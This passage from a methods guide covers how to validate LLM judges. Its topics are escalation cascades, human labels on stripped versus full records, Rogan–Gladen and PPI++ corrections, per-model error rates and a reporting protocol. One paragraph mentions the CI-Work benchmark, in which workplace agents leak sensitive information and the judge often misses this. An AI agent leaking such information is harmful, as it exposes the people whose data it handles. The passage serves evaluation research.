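Later work suggests that escalating to a stronger judge saves money but adds little accuracy. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had one of two cheap decision models judge first and sent its uncertain verdicts to an LLM judge. Even with escalation thresholds chosen in hindsight, these cascades beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. The judges often made the same mistakes. When Jev, one of the decision models, was most confident in a wrong answer, the LLM judges gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

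Those LLM judges received the same material as the decision models. Escalating to the full record should help more when a verdict is unclear because evidence is missing, since the second judge gets new material. Neither study tested this, so an evaluator should check it on records with known verdicts.

Inspect's built-in `cascade()` function can escalate answers from one grader to the next, but its default rule doesn't separate unclear verdicts from failures. As UK AISI's *Multiple Scorers* explains, it runs graders in order and stops at the first one that marks the answer correct. Both failures and unclear verdicts go to the next grader, so a bad answer gets several chances to pass. If two judges each independently pass 10% of bad answers, the cascade passes 19% (1 − 0.9²). UK AISI warns that early graders should not be prone to false positives, as judges with less context often are. An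 evaluator who wants to escalate only unclear verdicts should write a custom scorer.

Escalating unclear verdicts won't catch a confident but wrong pass, such as the one for the peanut tart, so people also need to read a sample of the passes.

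## Checking the judge against people who read the full record

Evaluators usually test a judge by having people grade some of the same records. If those people see only the stripped-down record that the judge sees, high agreement shows just that they and the judge interpret it similarly.

Some researchers deliberately give people the same information as the judge. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, did this with three experts so that differences in information couldn't affect the result. *The Culture Within* (2026) gave people and two judges the same documented cultural norm, situation and response, and asked whether the response followed the norm. People agreed with one judge 86% of the time (kappa 0.72) and with the other 87% of the time (kappa 0.73). This is a fair test of how well a judge reads, and it may be enough when everything that matters is in view.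 But it can't detect a fact that was removed from what both the people and the judge saw.

### Four sets of verdicts

An evaluator can separate reading errors from missing evidence by collecting four sets of verdicts on the same records. Both the judge and people grade each record from the stripped view and from the full record.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Judge with stripped view, people with stripped view | Whether the judge reads the view as people do |
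| People with stripped view, people with full record | What the cut hides from a careful reader |
| Judge with full record, people with full record | Whether the judge can handle the full record |
| Judge with stripped view, people with full record | Whether the verdicts the evaluator plans to report are right |
| Judge with stripped view, judge with full record | How often the cut changes the judge's verdict |

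An evaluator who can make only one comparison with people should give them the full record and the judge the stripped view, because the evaluation will use the judge's verdicts from the stripped view. The other comparisons help explain a bad result. If the judge does well with the full record but badly with the stripped view, it needs more of the record. If it does badly with both, the evaluator needs a better judge or rubric. Comparing the judge's own verdicts across the two views takes no human time, but it won't reveal a failure that the judge misses in both.

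Someone who has read about an allergy in the full record can't ignore it when grading the stripped view, so either different people should grade the two views, or the same people should grade the stripped view first. At least two people should grade each record in each view, to measure how much graders agree with each other.

### One judge, two agreement figures

Take the earlier example of 1,000 records with 200 failures, 80 of them invisible in the stripped view. The judge flagged 108 visible failures, 2 invisible ones and 20 sound records. Suppose that people who see the stripped view flag exactly the 120 visible failures:

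| | People flag | People pass |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 108 | 22 |
| Judge passes | 12 | 858 |

The judge and the human readers agree on 96.6% of the records. The judge flags 13% and the readers flag 12%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.13 × 0.12 + 0.87 × 0.88 = 0.781, and kappa is 0.84.

People who read the full record flag all 200 failures:

| | People flag | People pass |
|---|---|---|
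| Judge flags | 110 | 20 |
| Judge passes | 90 | 780 |

Agreement is now 89%, chance agreement is 72.2%, and kappa is 0.60. The judge's verdicts are the same in both tables, but its miss rate is 10% in the first (12 of 120) and 45% in the second (90 of 200).

The other comparisons show that removing context causes most of the disagreement. The people who saw the stripped record made no mistakes with what they had, but their kappa with the people who read the full record is only 0.71. If the judge saw the full record and caught 90% of all failures at the same false alarm rate, its kappa with the people who read the full record would be 0.88.

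People can find the cause with less work by reading only full records and then checking whether the stripped view contained the evidence for each failure the judge missed. Here they would find that the stripped view lacked the evidence for 78 of the 90 missed failures and that the judge overlooked it in the other 12.

A judge that passed everything would reach 80% agreement, so even 89% is less impressive than it sounds. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) describes a real case of this problem. A panel of LLMs checked BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs for testing grammar, and flagged 1.7% of the pairs when 5.5% needed flagging. Most of the benchmark's labels were right, so a panel that rarely flagged anything looked accurate.

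### Correcting the reported rate

With labels from the full record, the evaluator can correct the judge's reported failure rate. The correction uses the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of real failures it flags (1 minus the miss rate), and its *specificity*, the share of sound records it passes (1 minus the false alarm rate). The judge flags some real failures and some sound records, so:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

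Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, sensitivity is 110/200 = 0.55 and specificity is 780/800 = 0.975. Applying the formula to the reported 13% gives (0.13 + 0.975 − 1) / (0.55 + 0.975 − 1) = 0.105 / 0.525 = 20%, the correct rate.

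Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They estimate the rate of correct answers rather than failures, so their sensitivity is the specificity here, and vice versa. Anyone copying their code should check which outcome it counts as positive.

The formula can't correct for labels from people who saw too little. With the stripped-view labels, sensitivity appears to be 108/120 = 0.90, specificity is still 0.975, and the corrected rate is 12%, the rate of visible failures. This is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 13%, because the correction removed the false alarms that had been offsetting some of the missed failures.

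The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the labelled records as on the rest. Sensitivity and specificity must add up to well over 1. Here the denominator is 0.525, so an error of one point in the reported rate becomes almost two points in the corrected rate. If the judge reports fewer failures than its false alarms alone would produce, the formula returns a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction on 65,704 pairs of review comments, sets such results to zero.

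Even a perfect correction fixes only the overall rate, not the verdicts on individual records.

### Why each model needs its own labels

When a judge sees only a stripped record, the same judge can have a different sensitivity for each model under test, because the share of failures that are invisible in that record can differ between models.

The earlier Models A, B and C show what happens if an evaluator measures the error rates on Model A and reuses them:

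| Model | True failure rate | Reported | Corrected with Model A's sensitivity | Model's own sensitivity | Corrected with its own sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 13.0% | 20.0% | 0.55 | 20% |
| B | 20% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 0.20 | 20% |
| C | 10% | 10.4% | 15.0% | 0.81 | 10% |

The judge's report already put Models B and C in the wrong order, and reusing Model A's sensitivity widens the gap between them from 4.4 to 8.3 points.

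Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same kind of reversal in real data. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but raw verdicts from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened the gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with sensitivity plus specificity exceeding 1 by only 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen.

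Measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model removed the confident reversal, but it gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Separate labels for each model are necessary, but they aren't enough with a judge this weak.

A judge's error rate can also vary by agent. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), one GPT-4o judge passed between 4.7% and 17.9% of failed web runs, depending on the agent. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) quotes an earlier analysis of three judges on AgentRewardBench. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successful runs in the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Length may not be the cause, since long runs differ in other ways, but a judge like this would unfairly penalise an agent whose successful runs are longer.

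### Putting an interval around the result

A corrected rate is uncertain because the evaluator estimates both the reported rate and the judge's error rates from samples. Suppose people read 200 more full records, chosen at random from the same source, and find 40 failures and 160 sound records. The judge flags 22 of the failures and passes 156 of the sound records. The table compares four ways to estimate the failure rate, with approximate 95% intervals.

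| Method | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts on the 1,000 records, uncorrected | 13% | 11–15% |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 20% | 12–28% |
| The 200 human labels alone | 20% | 14–26% |
| Human labels combined with the judge's verdicts (PPI++) | 20% | 15–25% |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest and excludes the true rate. It accounts for chance in which records the evaluator tested, but is calculated as if every verdict were correct.

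The Rogan–Gladen interval is wider than the one from the human labels alone, so the evaluator would do better to ignore this judge's verdicts than to correct them this way. Lee and colleagues found that this can happen with real judges too. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the correction to beat using the human labels directly, though GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

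*PPI++*, a form of prediction-powered inference, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to refine them:

estimate = human rate in the labelled sample + λ × (judge's rate on all records − judge's rate in the labelled sample)

If the judge flags a larger share of the full set than of the labelled sample, the sample probably contained too few failures, so the estimate goes up. The weight λ is small when the judge is poor, so a useless judge has little effect on the estimate.

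Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because, unlike PPI++, it still works when failures are more common in the labelled records than in the rest, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler prefers PPI++ with separate labels for each model, because error rates often change between models. Fiedler's advice seems safer for a judge with a stripped view, because an evaluator can make sure the labelled records are a random sample but can't control how many of a new model's failures are invisible to the judge.

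A simulation by Ameur and colleagues supports this. It compared four agents whose runs differed in ways that affected the judge's accuracy. Correcting every agent's score with the same error rates gave results that were off by up to 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. Combining the judge's verdicts with a random human audit of each agent kept the bias below 0.3 points.

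All these intervals are too narrow if the evaluator treats related records as independent. Ten runs of one task provide less information than one run of each of ten tasks, so the evaluator should resample whole tasks when calculating the intervals.

### What people saw in published validations

Published studies seldom include more than one or two of the four sets of verdicts. Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026), in *iOSWorld*, come closer than most to including all four. They had people grade 128 runs by an agent on a simulated iPhone, and tested two judges. The judge that saw the whole run agreed with people about success 89% of the time (kappa 0.77), while the judge that saw one screen at a time agreed 80% of the time (kappa 0.61). Of 1,094 separate requirements, the whole-run judge wrongly accepted 79 and the one-screen judge 188.

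The smaller view may not be the only reason. Software counted a requirement as met if the one-screen judge accepted it on any screen, so one wrong acceptance was enough to pass an unmet requirement. Agreement with the whole-run judge was also lower for two other agents (kappa 0.60 and 0.49), though each had only 32 runs.

In Chae, Yeom and colleagues' *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark on Korean fire-safety law, people saw more than the judge. GPT-4o graded answers by comparing them with an official answer, while two of the researchers also had the relevant legal texts. The table gives shares of all answers:

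| | People pass | People fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge fails | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge and the people agreed on 88.3% of the answers, which gives a kappa of 0.74. The judge wrongly failed 10.8% of all answers, and since people passed 72%, its false alarm rate was 15%. It wrongly passed 0.9% of all answers, a miss rate of about 3%. Overall, the judge failed 37.9% of the answers, compared with 28% for people.

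Most of the false alarms involved short official answers. The judge tended to mark an answer wrong for including details that the official answer lacked. People could look those details up in the law, so missing context may well have contributed. Giving GPT-4o the same legal texts would test this.

Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand for Bloom, covering 12 behaviours, and compared their scores with those of 11 judges. Claude Opus 4.1 matched the human scores best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Opus agreed with people most often at the top and bottom of the scale, which is useful because Bloom's main metric depends on a threshold rather than on the order of the scores.

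With only 40 transcripts, the true value behind the 0.86 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.93, and three or four transcripts per behaviour are too few to show whether the judge works for any particular behaviour. The researchers had also refined the judge's prompt by studying the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which probably helped those two models. The result supports verdicts on redacted transcripts only if the human labellers could see the redacted material.

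Gupta and colleagues also tested reliability by having judges score the same transcripts five times, using 50 from each of several evaluations. The Claude models' scores, especially Sonnet 4's, almost never changed. GPT-5's scores varied much more, particularly without extended reasoning.

The direction of the disagreements can matter as much as their number. In *CI-Work* (2026), which tests whether workplace agents leak sensitive information, people reviewed the agent's final action and a list of sensitive items. The judge matched their majority verdict 88% of the time. But in 38 of the 43 mismatches, people noticed that the agent had used sensitive information and the judge missed it, so the benchmark probably understates leaks.

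### When people disagree with one another

A judge can't match human raters who don't agree with each other. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people scored how comprehensively models had reasoned about court cases, and their agreement was barely above chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.09). A judge's low correlation with scores like these could mean that the judge is poor or that the raters shared no standard.

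Other studies can rule that out because they also measure how well people agree with one another. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people's ratings had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, so any large gap between a judge and these raters is due to the judge. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.71 between the judge and people, and 0.76 between people. Readers need the second figure to see that the judge was close to the practical limit.

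It also matters whether the evaluator compares the judge with one person or with an average. If one rater's reliability is r, and raters make independent errors, the reliability of the average of k raters is:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of ways to grade legal answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts 0.96 for the average of all 17, which matches the study's result. The highest correlation a perfect judge could reach with a set of grades is roughly the square root of their reliability, which is 0.76 for a single professor and 0.98 for the average. The same judge can therefore look mediocre or excellent depending on which grades it is compared with.

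*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) accounted for this disagreement when testing a judge for German law exams. Three people graded each of 45 solutions using the same rubric as the judge, without knowing who or what had written it. On a 100-point scale, their highest and lowest scores for a solution were 23.9 points apart on average. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, was typically 10.8 points from their average, so by that standard it deviated no more than a human grader.

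On the 30 human-written solutions, some of them written with AI help, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the average human score, and its pass-or-fail verdicts had a kappa of 0.60. The correlation fell to 0.64 on the 15 solutions written by language models, the kind the benchmark is meant to grade. In a test of whether the judge could replace a human reviewer, it matched or beat three of the five reviewers on human-written solutions but none of them on the models' solutions. The samples are small, but a judge that works on human writing still needs a separate check on model output.

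The judge in the 1,000-record example also has a kappa of 0.60, but for a different reason. In that example, people agreed perfectly and the judge lacked evidence, so more context would help. In the exam study, the judge had the whole solution and people disagreed about what score it deserved, so more context probably wouldn't help.

Human raters can agree and still be wrong, since two people who skim forty messages can both overlook the allergy. You can estimate how many failures raters miss by planting some in the records they read. If raters disagree because the rubric has a gap, as in the Thai bar exam study, adding more raters would only average their scores without fixing the rubric.

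### A protocol for checking and reporting

1. **Fix the judge before anyone labels.** This includes its model, prompt, settings and stripping code. If the evaluator adjusts the stripping after seeing the labels, those records no longer give a fair test. Gupta and colleagues finished the judge's prompt before labelling their 40 transcripts.

2. **Choose the sample size in advance.** Stopping as soon as the result looks decisive makes ordinary intervals unreliable. When Ameur and colleagues rechecked nominal 95% intervals after every run, the intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of their simulations.

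3. **Sample passes as well as failures, separately for each model under test.** In the example, people who read only the 130 flagged records would find 110 real failures and none of the other 90. A small sample of passes isn't enough. If 50 passes contain no failures, the true share could still be almost 6%, or about 50 of the 870 passed records.

4. **Sample by length.** Include short, medium and long records, because the judge's errors may differ between them and long ones can be too rare in a small random sample.

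5. **Weight the results.** Suppose people read 100 flagged records and 100 passed ones, and find 85 and 10 failures. The judge seems to have caught 85 of 95, or 89%. But each flagged record in the sample stands for 1.3 records and each passed one for 8.7. With those weights, sensitivity is about 56%, close to the true 55%. Length groups need weights too.

6. **Give people the full record and hide the judge's verdict.** Nagl's review warns that graders are drawn towards a grade they have already seen. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, also plan to keep the judges' scores from their experts, though they haven't run that stage yet. At least two people should grade each record independently before they discuss any disagreement.

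7. **Repeat the check after any change.** If only the judge or the stripping code changes, the evaluator can keep the full-record labels and rerun the judge on the same records, though a few fresh ones help to guard against tuning the judge to the old set. Labels made from a stripped view become much less useful when the view changes. A new model under test, or a new version of one, needs new labels.

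8. **Publish the counts.** *CheckerBench* (2026) gives all four cells of the table for each comparison between judge and people, such as 21, 3, 2 and 74. From these a reader can calculate the miss rate, the false alarm rate or kappa. The report should also give the agreement among people, the number of unclear verdicts, the raw and corrected rates for each model, and their intervals.

9. **Publish the judge's exact view.** The most useful form is one complete grading prompt, exactly as the software sent it, next to the full record it came from and a description of what the human raters saw. For the dinner conversation, a reader comparing the two could see at once that the allergy and the alcohol rule were missing.
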